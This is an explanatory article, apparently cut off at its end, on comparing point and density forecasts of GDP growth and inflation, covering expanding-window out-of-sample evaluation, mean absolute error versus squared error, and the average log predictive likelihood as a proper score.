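# Comparing point and density macroeconomic forecasts with mean absolute error and average log predictive likelihood in expanding-window evaluations

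## Point forecasts, density forecasts and replaying the past

Economists compare statistical models for forecasting GDP growth and inflation by replaying the past. They go back to an earlier quarter, estimate each model on the data up to that quarter, forecast the next few quarters and check the forecasts against what happened. Then they move forward one quarter and repeat until the data run out. They commonly summarize the results with two scores. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the error when each forecast is a single number, and the average log predictive likelihood (ALPL) is used for forecasts that are whole probability distributions. They usually report both relative to a benchmark, a simple model that a more elaborate one should beat.

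### The series and their units

Statistical agencies publish GDP once a quarter. In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) does this. Its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that real GDP, which is output adjusted for price changes, grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in 2026Q3. An annual rate is the growth a full year would show if all four quarters matched this one. Output rose by only about 1.06 percent between the second quarter and the third, and 1.0106 to the fourth power is roughly 1.043. Inflation in the prices households pay, measured by the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), was 2.1 percent at an annual rate, or about half a percent over the quarter.

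Researchers often take a shortcut with logarithms and compute growth as

$$y_t = 400 \times (\ln \text{GDP}_t - \ln \text{GDP}_{t-1}).$$

James Hamilton does so in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), which gives an average of 3.1 percent since 1947. In an ordinary quarter the two conventions differ by about a tenth of a point: the BEA's 4.3 percent becomes 4.2 under the log formula. The gap widens when GDP changes sharply. The BEA's third estimate for 2020Q2 was −31.4 percent, while the log formula gives −37.7. A forecaster who mixed the conventions would record an error of about six points in that quarter even with a perfect forecast.

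An error of one percentage point at an annual rate is only about a quarter of a percent of the quarter's output, so annualized errors look larger than they are. The series are also short. There are 318 observations of US GDP growth from 1947Q2 to 2026Q3, which is very little data for some of the models below.

### One forecast, stated two ways

A point forecast is a single number. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), for example, the median forecast of the 32 panelists for GDP growth in 2026Q4 was 2.3 percent. The panelists also gave, on average, a 20.0 percent chance that GDP would fall in that quarter. The point forecast doesn't determine this probability, because 2.3 percent is compatible with either a negligible or a large risk of contraction.

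A density forecast gives a probability to every range of values. If growth follows a normal distribution, the panel's median forecast of 2.3 percent and mean probability of 20 percent that growth is negative are enough to sketch one. The standard deviation is then about 2.7 percentage points, and growth has a 53 percent chance of landing between 0 and 4 percent and a 27 percent chance of exceeding 4. The middle half of the distribution runs from about 0.5 to 4.1 percent. This is a sketch and not the panel's own density, because normality is an assumption and a median of forecasts and a mean of probabilities need not describe any one panelist's view. The survey does collect probabilities range by range, but for growth over whole calendar years.

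The curve a model produces in this way is its predictive density. Probabilities are areas under the curve, not its heights at single values. The sketched curve peaks at a height of about 0.15 per percentage point, so a range half a percentage point wide around 2.3 percent holds roughly 7 percent of the probability.

Many published densities appear as percentiles or bands. The New York Fed's *Outlook-at-Risk*, a monthly set of estimated distributions for US growth, unemployment and inflation, reports the 10th percentile of future growth, which is the rate that growth has an estimated 10 percent chance of falling below. In November 2019, the 10th percentile for average growth over the next four quarters was −0.1 percent.

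A point forecast can be tolerable even when the density forecast is bad. Four New York Fed researchers reconstructed what their model of current-quarter growth would have shown during the pandemic, in a 2023 post on the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics. For 2020Q2 the final estimate was −36.6 percent, against a first official figure of −32.9. A miss of 3.7 points is not shocking for such a quarter, but the 68 percent probability band was only 2.8 points wide by the end of the quarter, so the outcome lay well outside it. Under a normal distribution with that band, a miss at least that large should happen about one time in a hundred.

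Public debate still focuses mostly on point forecasts. Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2025), in *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*, checked the main forecasting report of each G7 central bank and found no explicit measure of uncertainty in those of Canada, France and Germany. Japan's report was a partial case.

Each forecast also has an origin and a horizon. The origin is the last quarter whose data the forecast may use, and the horizon, written *h*, is the number of quarters from the origin to the quarter being forecast. In the survey example, the panelists answered during 2026Q3, when the latest GDP figure was for 2026Q2, so their forecast for "next quarter", 2026Q4, has a horizon of two. Some writers, including Becker and colleagues, instead count from the date the forecaster makes the forecast.

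### The models that recur

In the simplest model, the random walk, next quarter's value equals this quarter's plus an unpredictable shock, so the point forecast at every horizon is the last observed value. After growth of 4.3 percent in 2026Q3, a random walk for growth gives a forecast of 4.3 percent for every later quarter.

An autoregression predicts a series from its own recent values. With one lag, it is $y_{t+1} = c + b\,y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the shock. If $b = 0.3$ and $c = 2.17$, which are illustrative values, average growth is 3.1 percent. After a quarter of 4.3 percent growth, the forecast for the next quarter is 2.17 + 0.3 × 4.3, or about 3.5 percent. An iterated forecast feeds that result back into the equation, which gives 3.2 for the quarter after and then 3.1, so the forecast drifts back to the average. A direct forecast instead uses a separate regression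 for each horizon *h* that regresses growth on its value *h* quarters earlier.

The random walk and the autoregression both serve as benchmarks. According to Clark and McCracken (2013), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions*, early work commonly used the random walk, and comparison with autoregressions became common because they forecast many, though not all, variables more accurately.

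A vector autoregression (VAR) predicts several series jointly, each from the recent past of all of them. Interest rates can then help to forecast inflation, for example, but the number of coefficients grows quickly. With 20 series and four lags, each equation has 81 coefficients and the system has 1,620. A Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR) adds a prior, a probability distribution over the coefficients that the economist sets before looking at the data. A typical prior pulls the coefficients toward a simple model, such as a random walk for each series, and they move far from it only if the data are informative. Clark and McCracken report that BVARs have often forecast better than VARs estimated by ordinary least squares, with larger gains in larger models, though they cite a counterexample. Economists can also use priors to include economic knowledge. Gustafsson and Villani (2025), in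 *Variational inference for steady-state BVARs*, describe a version with a prior on each series' long-run mean, and note that central banks routinely use it.

Economists can add stochastic volatility to any of these models. The standard versions assume that shocks have the same typical size in every period, so a calm decade and a crisis get forecasts of equal width. Under stochastic volatility, the variance of the shocks changes from quarter to quarter, often with its logarithm following a random walk. The density then widens in turbulent times and narrows in quiet ones, which affects the spread of the forecast more than its centre. Consistent with that, Martin, Frazier and colleagues (2023) report in their review, *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance*, that the gains from stochastic volatility are largest on measures that use the entire density.

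### How a Bayesian model produces a density

Once a Bayesian model has seen the data it has no single set of coefficients. It has a posterior distribution, which combines the prior with the evidence and shows how plausible each set of values is. The predictive density averages over all of them:

$$p(y_{T+1} \mid y_{1:T}) = \int p(y_{T+1} \mid \theta, y_{1:T})\, p(\theta \mid y_{1:T})\, d\theta.$$

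Here $y_{1:T}$ is the data up to the origin $T$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's unknown parameters. The first term inside the integral is the forecast density for one particular $\theta$, and the second is the posterior weight on that $\theta$.

For most models this integral can't be solved by hand, so economists simulate. The computer draws one set of parameters from the posterior, then draws a random shock with the variance those parameters imply and calculates next quarter's growth. For longer horizons it feeds that value back into the model and draws another shock. With stochastic volatility it also simulates the path of the variance. Repeating this, say, 10,000 times gives 10,000 possible values for each future quarter, and these draws represent the predictive density. If 2,000 of the draws for 2026Q4 are negative, the model's probability of a contraction is 20 percent. The median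 or mean of the draws serves as the point forecast, so one simulation yields both kinds of forecast.

The draws differ because future shocks are random and the parameters are uncertain. Parameter uncertainty contributes more when data are scarce.

A density forecast can also be made without simulation. For monthly inflation, *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) puts a normal distribution around the point forecast of a simple autoregressive model, with a separate spread for each horizon. Becker and colleagues build intervals around the International Monetary Fund's point forecasts, using the size of the Fund's past errors instead of a time-series model.

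### Why fit to the past is a poor guide

Estimating each model once on all the data and keeping the one that fits best favors larger models, though it would be much easier. A VAR contains the autoregression as the special case where the coefficients on all other variables are zero. Least squares minimizes the sum of squared errors in the sample, so over the same quarters and with the same lags the VAR can never fit worse than the autoregression, even if the other variables are pure noise. With 81 coefficients per equation and 160 quarters of data, much of the fit will be due to chance. The coefficients will partly reflect shocks that will not recur, which makes the forecasts worse. Martin and colleagues give this overfitting as the reason large macroeconomic models tend to forecast badly without a prior to restrain them.

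An out-of-sample evaluation scores a model only on quarters that were not used to estimate it, so extra coefficients help only if they capture something that persists. This requires keeping later information out of the forecasts. The New York Fed follows the same rule in *Outlook-at-Risk*, estimating each distribution only from what was available at the time, to avoid what it calls "look ahead" bias.

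Forecasting from a single origin would give just one outcome per horizon, far too little to judge a model by. So economists use many origins, most often with an expanding window: an estimation sample with a fixed start that grows by one quarter at each origin. Econometricians also call it the recursive scheme. (A rolling window instead drops its oldest quarter whenever it gains a new one.) In *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (2026), the first estimation sample runs from 1960Q1 to 1999Q4 and the forecasts reach up to four quarters ahead. The first three rounds of that design look like this:

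| Forecast origin | Estimation sample | *h* = 1 | *h* = 2 | *h* = 3 | *h* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999Q4 | 1960Q1–1999Q4 | 2000Q1 | 2000Q2 | 2000Q3 | 2000Q4 |
| 2000Q1 | 1960Q1–2000Q1 | 2000Q2 | 2000Q3 | 2000Q4 | 2001Q1 |
| 2000Q2 | 1960Q1–2000Q2 | 2000Q3 | 2000Q4 | 2001Q1 | 2001Q2 |

Every model is re-estimated for each row. The quarter 2000Q4 appears in all three rows, first as a forecast four quarters ahead, then three, then two. The later forecasts use more data, so economists usually score each horizon separately.

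Other studies use the same design with different dates. The first estimation sample in *A Flexible Approach to Augmenting a Bayesian VAR with Nonlinear Factors* (2025) ends in 2001Q4, and the data run to 2023Q4, which leaves 88 quarters to forecast one step ahead. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) scores forecasts of GDP growth, inflation and the federal funds rate over 116 quarters, from 1991Q1 to 2019Q4. The evaluation sample is the set of quarters whose outcomes count toward the scores, and it typically contains about a hundred quarters.

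After the last round, the economist has a list of forecasts and matching outcomes for each model, variable and horizon. Agencies revise their data, so the economist must choose which estimate to treat as the outcome. For example, the Philadelphia Fed's panel predicted growth of 2.5 percent for 2026Q3. The error was 0.9 points against the BEA's first estimate of 3.4 percent, but 1.8 points against the second estimate of 4.3 percent a month later. MAE then averages the absolute gaps between the point forecasts and the chosen outcomes, and ALPL averages the log of the density each model had placed on those outcomes.

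## What mean absolute error measures and rewards

For one variable *i* and one horizon *h*, the formula for the MAE is:

$$\text{MAE}_{i,h} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} \left| y_{i,t+h} - \hat{y}_{i,t+h|t} \right|$$

Here $\hat{y}_{i,t+h|t}$ is the point forecast a model makes at origin $t$ for quarter $t+h$, $y_{i,t+h}$ is the outcome, and the sum runs over the $N$ origins whose outcomes are included in the evaluation. Suppose a model forecasts growth of 2.0, 2.5, 1.8 and 2.3 percent for four quarters, and actual growth is 3.0, 2.1, −0.6 and 2.5 percent. The absolute errors are 1.0, 0.4, 2.4 and 0.2, so the MAE is 1.0 percentage point.

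The MAE has the same units as the variable, so it is easy to interpret, and these forecasts missed by an average of one point of annualized growth. Because of these units, an MAE for growth isn't comparable with an MAE for an interest rate, which is one reason economists usually divide by a benchmark's MAE. The MAE doesn't depend on the sign of the errors, so it doesn't show that the four forecasts above were 0.4 points too high on average.

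### The median, the mean and a one-in-ten recession

Mean absolute error scores a single number, so a density forecast must first be reduced to one. The best number to use depends on the score. For absolute error, it is the median of the density, the value with half the probability on each side.

Expected absolute error is lowest when the forecast is the median of the outcome distribution. Raising a forecast $x$ by a tiny amount $d$ adds $d$ to the error for outcomes below $x$, which have probability $F(x)$, where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function. It subtracts $d$ from the error for outcomes above $x$, which have probability $1 - F(x)$. The expected absolute error therefore changes by $d\,(2F(x) - 1)$. This is negative when $F(x)$ is below one half and positive when it is above, so the minimum is where $F(x) = 1/2$.

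For squared error, the expected score splits into two parts:

$$E(Y - x)^2 = \text{Var}(Y) + (\mu - x)^2$$

where $\mu$ is the mean. The forecaster can't change the variance, and the other part vanishes at $x = \mu$. So the mean minimizes expected squared error.

If the density is symmetric, the mean and the median coincide, so the choice between them doesn't matter. If instead growth will be 2 percent with probability 0.9 and −6 percent with probability 0.1, the median is 2 percent and the mean is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 6 = 1.2 percent.

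| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (median) | 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 | 0.1 × 64 = 6.4 |
| 1.2 (mean) | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 7.2 = 1.44 | 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 51.84 = 5.76 |

A forecaster who thinks the outcome has a 90% chance of being 2 and will otherwise be far lower, with a mean of 1.2, should report the median, 2, if scored by MAE and the mean, 1.2, if scored by squared error. If those beliefs are correct, the forecast of 2 will be exactly right nine times in ten and badly wrong the tenth time, while the forecast of 1.2 will never be exactly right.

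The proof also shows that the median depends only on how much probability lies on each side of it, not on how far away the outcomes are. If growth in the recession were −20 instead of −6, the mean would drop to −0.2 but the median would stay at 2. In this example, MAE gives a forecaster no reason to account for the recession until its probability reaches one half.

### Consistent scores

Statisticians have a general term for the match between a score and the number it calls for. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, builds on earlier work by Murphy and Daan and defines it as follows. Let $S(x, y)$ be a score for forecast $x$ and outcome $y$, with lower values better, and let $T(F)$ be a feature of the density, such as its mean. The score is consistent for $T$ if

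$$E_F\, S(T(F), Y) \le E_F\, S(x, Y)$$

for every distribution $F$ in the class under study and every alternative forecast $x$. In words, a forecaster who believes $F$ can't expect a better score than the one they get by reporting $T(F)$. The score is strictly consistent if every other number gives a worse expected score. Absolute error is consistent for the median, and squared error is consistent for the mean.

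The same idea applies to other quantiles. For the quantile at probability $\alpha$, the usual consistent score is $(\mathbb{1}\{x \ge y\} - \alpha)(x - y)$, where $\mathbb{1}$ is one if the condition in braces holds and zero otherwise. For example, the New York Fed's 10th percentile for average growth over the four quarters after November 2019 was −0.1 percent. Growth of 2 percent would bring a penalty of 0.21, and growth of −3 percent a penalty of 2.61. The score weights misses more heavily when growth falls below the forecast, because outcomes below the 10th percentile should be rare. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the score is half the absolute error. Averaging it over all values of $\alpha$ gives, up to a constant, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which generalizes absolute error to whole densities.

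Some features of a density have no strictly consistent score, and those that do are called elicitable. Osband found a necessary condition in 1985: if two distributions share a value of the feature, any mixture of them must have that value too. The variance fails this test. It is zero when growth is certain to be 2 and zero when growth is certain to be −6, but it is 5.76 for the nine-to-one mixture of the two in the example above. Gneiting proved that expected shortfall, the average outcome in, say, the worst 5 percent of cases, also fails. Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, extended that result to a broad family of financial risk measures that includes expected shortfall. An economist can therefore use a single average score to rank two models on their 10th percentiles for growth, but not on their expected shortfalls alone.

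### Gneiting's simulation

A mismatch between a forecast and the score used to evaluate it can reverse a ranking that should be obvious. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset value and had imaginary forecasters predict each day's value one day ahead. The value is the square of a normal variable with mean zero and variance $\sigma_t^2$, which equals 0.05 plus 0.20 times the previous day's value plus 0.75 times the previous day's variance.

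The "statistician" knows this process and the current variance, and she reports the true mean, $\sigma_t^2$. The "optimist" always reports 5, and the "pessimist" always reports 0.05. Gneiting added "Mr. Bayes", who knows as much as the statistician but reports the optimal forecast for the score in use. For absolute error this is the true median, $0.455\,\sigma_t^2$.

| Forecaster | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
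|---|---|---|
| Statistician (true mean) | 0.97 | 5.07 |
| Optimist (always 5) | 4.35 | 22.73 |
| Pessimist (always 0.05) | 0.96 | 7.61 |
| Mr. Bayes (true median for MAE, true mean for squared error) | 0.86 | 5.07 |

Under MAE, a forecaster who predicts 0.05 every day narrowly beats a statistician who knows the true process and forecasts the mean. This happens because the distribution is highly skewed. A squared normal variable falls below its mean about 68 percent of the time, so the statistician's forecast is too high on about two days out of three. The process averages 1, so the forecast of 0.05 misses by a little under 1 on average, and the statistician's average error is nearly the same.

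The problem was that the forecasters were asked for one number and scored on another, not that absolute error is a defective score. If a forecaster with the same knowledge as the statistician submits the median, MAE ranks that forecaster clearly best, with an error 11 percent below the statistician's. Macroeconomic densities are also far less skewed than a squared normal variable, so a reversal this stark is unlikely in a comparison of GDP growth forecasts. Smaller distortions are still possible, and they could change the ranking because the gaps between serious models are often small too.

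### Which number to submit

A study that scores by MAE should use the median of each model's predictive draws as the point forecast. With 10,000 sorted draws, the median is the midpoint between the 5,000th and 5,001st. If the draws are independent, the random error in that median is only about 0.03 points for a density like the one sketched earlier for 2026Q4, which has a standard deviation of 2.7 points.

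The rule has to apply to every model, including the benchmark. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes machine-learning papers that compare methods by MAE but fit only their own method to minimize absolute error, while the competing methods minimize squared error. A macroeconomic study would be unfair in the same way if it submitted medians for its new model and means for the autoregressive benchmark.

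Submitting the median also lets forecasters convert exactly between log growth and compounded annual growth. Each is an increasing function of the other, so converting the median of one gives the median of the other. This doesn't work for the mean, because the conversion is nonlinear.

How much does it cost to submit the mean by mistake? For a smooth density, the extra expected absolute error is roughly

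$$f(m)\,(\mu - m)^2$$

where $m$ is the median, $\mu$ the mean and $f(m)$ the height of the density at the median. The sketched density for 2026Q4 has a height of 0.15 and an expected absolute error of about 2.2 points. With similar numbers, a gap of 0.2 points between mean and median would add 0.006 points to the error, or 0.3 percent, which is negligible. A gap of a full point would add about 0.15, or 7 percent.

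When a growth forecast allows for recession risk, reporting its mean instead of its median slightly raises the expected absolute error. Suppose growth has a 90 percent chance of coming from an ordinary regime, centred on 2.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2, and a 10 percent chance of coming from a recession regime, centred on −4 percent with a standard deviation of 4. The median is 2.45 and the mean is 2.03. The expected absolute error is 2.11 for the median and 2.14 for the mean, a difference of 1.5 percent. That difference could decide a comparison between two models whose errors are two percent apart, but it wouldn't matter if they were 20 percent apart.

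Whether such gaps arise depends on the model. In a linear VAR with normal shocks, the one-quarter-ahead density is nearly symmetric, and stochastic volatility alone only fattens both tails. At longer horizons the model multiplies uncertain coefficients together, which can introduce some skew. Models that let volatility affect the level of growth, as in *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels*, produce more. If high volatility lowers growth, the draws with the largest shocks are also centred lowest, and the density gets a long lower tail. Interest rates near zero may also cause skew, at least in a model that stops the rate from falling much further, because the draws then bunch near the floor with a tail above it.

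Point forecasts from people are harder to evaluate because the forecasters may not have been told which number to report. Gneiting quotes Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who noted in 2009 that some respondents may give means and others medians or modes when they forecast quantities such as firm profits and GDP growth. *Loss Function Assumptions in Rational Expectations Tests on Financial Analysts' Earnings Forecasts* offers some evidence from finance by revisiting the finding that analysts use public information inefficiently. The usual tests use least squares, which assumes that analysts try to minimize squared errors. Those tests reproduced most of the earlier findings of inefficiency, but regressions that assume analysts minimize absolute errors showed virtually none. The analysts may have been reporting something closer to medians. If macroeconomic forecasters do the same, an MAE comparison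 between a survey and a model's mean would slightly favour the survey.

*On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* compares common error measures in a large empirical study and finds only small discrepancies between their rankings, which suggests that the choice of measure matters little in practice. Discussing this line of work, Hewamalage and colleagues stress that the agreement appears when the sample is large. A macroeconomic evaluation with about a hundred quarters is not large, so its rankings could differ more. The median is easy to compute from existing draws, so there is little reason to risk using another point forecast.

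### Against root mean squared error

The main alternative to MAE is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error:

$$\text{RMSE}_{i,h} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} \left( y_{i,t+h} - \hat{y}_{i,t+h|t} \right)^2}$$

Taking the root brings the score back to percentage points, so RMSE has the same units as MAE, but it gives large misses more weight. In the four-quarter example at the start, the MAE is 1.0 and the RMSE is 1.3 because of the 2.4-point miss. RMSE is never below MAE, and the two are equal only if every miss is the same size. For normally distributed errors centred on zero, MAE is about 0.8 times RMSE, so a much lower ratio is a sign that a few quarters have unusually large errors.

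One extreme quarter raises MAE much less than RMSE. Suppose a model misses by 1.5 percentage points in each of 99 quarters and forecasts 2 percent growth for 2020Q2, when the BEA's third estimate was −31.4 percent. Over the 100 quarters, the MAE is 1.8 and the RMSE is 3.7. The 2020Q2 miss accounts for 18 percent of the sum of absolute errors and 83 percent of the sum of squared errors.

The right way to treat large errors depends on whom they affect, and neither treatment may fit exactly. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (Taggart, 2022) gives an example from temperature forecasting at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. Bureau staff thought the public would prefer five forecasts that were each off by 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one that was off by 4°C. They also thought a 9°C error was hardly worse for the Bureau's reputation than an 8°C error,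 so a 9°C error followed by a perfect forecast was better than errors of 8°C and 4°C.

| Errors the staff preferred | Errors they liked less | Mean absolute error (preferred vs. other) | Mean squared error (preferred vs. other) | Mean Huber loss (preferred vs. other) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five misses of 1°C | Four perfect forecasts and a 4°C miss | 1 vs. 0.8 | 1 vs. 3.2 | 0.5 vs. 1.5 |
| A 9°C miss and a perfect forecast | Misses of 8°C and 4°C | 4.5 vs. 6 | 40.5 vs. 40 | 11.25 vs. 13.5 |

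MAE wrongly ranks four perfect forecasts and a 4°C miss ahead of five small errors. Mean squared error wrongly ranks errors of 8°C and 4°C narrowly ahead of errors of 9°C and 0°C. The Bureau chose the Huber loss, which ranks both pairs correctly. It is quadratic for errors up to a threshold (3°C here) and linear beyond it. The forecast that minimises expected Huber loss lies in some sense between the median and the mean. However, someone has to choose the threshold, and there is no obvious value for GDP growth.

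### The case for squared error

The most common argument for squared error is that economists report means. Least squares estimates a conditional mean, Bayesian studies usually store the mean of the draws, and RMSE is consistent for the mean. Gneiting recounts a result by Savage that, up to a constant multiple and under some smoothness conditions, squared error is the only score consistent for the mean that depends on nothing but the forecast error. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) follows this logic explicitly, deriving the posterior mean as the best point forecast under quadratic loss and comparing models by RMSE. There's nothing wrong with that, but a habit of reporting means is a reason to choose a score that suits the forecast. With simulated draws, it's just as easy to choose the score first and compute the forecast that suits it, such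 as the median for mean absolute error.

Mean forecasts have the advantage that the means of the parts sum to the mean of the total, which is usually not true of medians. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?*, a 2022 commentary, gives an example with two skewed series, each with a mean of 2 and a median of 1.678. The medians sum to 3.356, but the median of the total is 3.672 if the series are uncorrelated, 3.420 if they are strongly positively correlated and 3.828 if they are negatively correlated. The mean of the total is 4 in every case. The commentary therefore recommends squared error for forecasts that must add up, or MAE if the densities are symmetric.

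This matters to a central bank that publishes forecasts for consumption, investment and GDP in one table and wants them to add up. It matters less in a model comparison, where each variable and horizon has its own score and the forecasts don't need to sum. An economist who wants the best median for annual growth can add up the quarters within each draw and take the median of the totals.

MAE gives one six-point error the same weight as six one-point errors, though policymakers may well think the single large error does more damage. In the example with a 10 percent recession risk, MAE rewards a point forecast that completely ignores that risk, which looks like a serious flaw in a tool for judging macroeconomic forecasts.

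The reply to this objection is that using squared error doesn't give readers a warning either. It moves the forecast from 2 to 1.2, which a reader will take to mean a slow quarter, not a one-in-ten chance of a slump. The density contains that information, so a density score is the way to reward a model for it. Squared error also makes the comparison depend heavily on a few quarters, as the pandemic example shows, and the mean depends on the tails of the density, which are the hardest part to estimate from a short quarterly sample. Taggart notes that changing the tails will generally change the mean, while the median responds only to changes at the median itself. On balance, the reply seems right for studies that report a density score alongside the point score, but the objection is stronger for studies that score only point forecasts.

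Absolute error has some theoretical support. Diebold (2014), in *point forecast accuracy evaluation*, a blog post about a paper with Minchul Shin, recalls that they set out to avoid choosing a loss function. They instead measured how far the distribution of a model's errors lies from that of a perfect forecast, whose errors are all zero. In its simplest form, this distance is the area between the two cumulative distributions, which equals the expected absolute error. Diebold wrote that absolute error had perhaps become his default.

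The choice of score is separate from the choice of estimation method. *Bayesian Median Autoregression for Robust Time Series Forecasting* (2020) replaces the normal shocks in an autoregression with Laplace shocks, which have fatter tails and make the model estimate a conditional median. On US macroeconomic data after the 2007–08 financial crisis, a version that averages over several such models beat its competitors even on RMSE. For producer prices, the competitors' RMSEs were 0.8 to 8.9 percent higher. A plausible reason is that extreme quarters affect the coefficient estimates less. If so, the gain comes from better estimates and is little evidence of whether MAE or RMSE is the better score.

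### What economists use

Squared error is more common than absolute error in economics. Gneiting counted the scores used in forecasting papers in the 2008 volumes of leading journals. Of nine papers in the *Journal of Business and Economic Statistics*, eight used squared error and two used absolute error, with some using both. All five in the *Journal of Econometrics* used squared error and none used absolute error. Absolute error was more common in the specialist journals. In the *International Journal of Forecasting*, 10 of 32 papers used absolute error and 21 used squared error. In the *Journal of Forecasting*, 13 of 25 used absolute error and 23 used squared error. Businesses use absolute error more often than squared error. In a 2007 survey that Gneiting cites, 36 percent of respondents used absolute error and 9 percent used squared error.

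These counts are old, but recent Bayesian work looks similar. *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* tracks cumulative squared errors, and *Forecasts with Bayesian vector autoregressions under real time conditions* (2020) pairs RMSE with the log predictive likelihood. *Forecasting in small open emerging economies Evidence from Thailand* (2025) saves all the draws for each forecast origin, along with their mean.

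The software described in *Forecasting with Bayesian Panel Vector Autoregressions Using the R Package bpvars* (2026) reports both root mean squared error (RMSE) and mean absolute error (MAE), but computes both from the mean of the draws. This makes very little difference for a near-symmetric density, but slightly inflates the MAE for a skewed one. In weather forecasting, *Probabilistic wind speed forecasting in Hungary* (2012) takes a cleaner approach, scoring the median of each predictive distribution by MAE and the mean by RMSE.

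## What the average log predictive likelihood measures and rewards

Mean absolute error takes one number from a density and ignores everything else in it. The log predictive likelihood (LPL) takes the height of the density at the value that occurred. For variable *i*, origin *t* and horizon *h*, it is

$$\text{LPL}_{i,t,h} = \ln p\left(y^{o}_{i,t+h} \mid y_{1:t}\right)$$

where $p$ is the model's predictive density for that variable, $y_{1:t}$ is the data up to the origin and $y^{o}_{i,t+h}$ is the observed outcome. The average log predictive likelihood (ALPL) is the mean over the $N$ origins in the evaluation:

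$$\text{ALPL}_{i,h} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} \text{LPL}_{i,t,h}$$

A higher ALPL is better because it means the model put more probability close to what happened. Statisticians usually call the LPL the log score, and some reverse its sign. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most recent statistical work treats such scores as losses, so lower is better. Economists who report ALPL do not reverse the sign.

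If the density is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the LPL has three parts:

$$\text{LPL} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi) - \ln\sigma - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{y^{o}-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

The log of a normal density has three terms. The first is a constant, about −0.92. The second, $-\ln\sigma$, falls as the density widens, wherever the outcome lands. The third, $-e^2/(2\sigma^2)$, lowers the score for a forecast error $e$, and the penalty depends on the size of the error in standard deviations, not in percentage points. With $\sigma = 2$, an error of 1 point gives −0.92 − 0.69 − 0.13 = −1.74, and an error of 4 points gives −0.92 − 0.69 − 2 = −3.61. The density is 0.176 at the first outcome and 0.027 at the second, a ratio of about 6.5.

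The four growth forecasts used earlier to illustrate MAE missed by 1.0, 0.4, 2.4 and 0.2 points. If each came with a normal density and a standard deviation of 2, the LPLs are −1.74, −1.63, −2.33 and −1.62, and the ALPL is −1.83. With a standard deviation of 1.3, the ALPL rises to −1.70, while the MAE stays at 1.0. That is the highest ALPL possible with a constant standard deviation, because the standard deviation that maximizes the ALPL in hindsight equals the RMSE.

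### Why the true density has the best expected score

Suppose growth comes from a density $f$ and a forecaster submits a density $g$. The expected score the forecaster gives up by not submitting $f$ is

$$E_f[\ln f(Y)] - E_f[\ln g(Y)] = \int f(y)\,\ln\frac{f(y)}{g(y)}\,dy$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $f$ to $g$. It can't be negative. For any positive $x$, $\ln x \le x - 1$, with equality only at $x = 1$. Setting $x = g/f$ gives

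$$\int f \ln\frac{g}{f}\,dy \;\le\; \int f\left(\frac{g}{f} - 1\right)dy \;\le\; 1 - 1 = 0$$

Reversing the sign shows that the divergence is at least zero, and it is zero only if $g$ and $f$ are the same density. A forecaster who believes $f$ therefore expects the best score from reporting $f$ and a lower score from reporting any other density. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one, so the log score is strictly proper.

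The logarithm is essential because averaging the density heights themselves would not give a proper score. Suppose outcomes follow a standard normal distribution. A forecaster who reports that distribution expects an average height of 0.28. One who instead reports a flat density between −0.5 and 0.5 expects 0.38, even though 62 percent of outcomes will fall outside that range, where the forecast assigns zero probability. Under the log score, each of those outcomes would score minus infinity.

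Gneiting and Raftery show that scoring forecasts by the average height of the density at the outcome, without taking logs, can reward overconfidence. They used 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of a weather model. The forecasts were overconfident, with a typical error of 3.30 millibars and a typical spread between runs of only 2.13. They centred a normal density on the average of the runs, multiplied its standard deviation by a factor $r$, and looked for the $r$ with the best average score. The average height was best at $r = 0.05$, which makes the forecasts twenty times narrower. The log score was best at $r = 2.41$, which widens them.

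Economists never learn the true density $f$, even after the outcome is known, so they can't compute the divergence for a single model. Mitchell and Hall (2005), in *Evaluating, comparing and combining density forecasts using the KLIC*, a paper on published fan charts for UK inflation, show why this doesn't prevent a comparison. The divergence of model 1 minus the divergence of model 2 is

$$E_f[\ln f - \ln g_1] - E_f[\ln f - \ln g_2] = E_f[\ln g_2 - \ln g_1]$$

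The unknown $\ln f$ cancels, leaving the difference between the two models' expected log scores, which the difference between their ALPLs estimates. The model with the higher expected score is closer to the truth in the Kullback–Leibler sense, though both models may still be far from it.

### Locality

The LPL depends only on the value of the predictive density at the outcome, so how the model spread the rest of its probability doesn't affect the score. Statisticians call such a score local.

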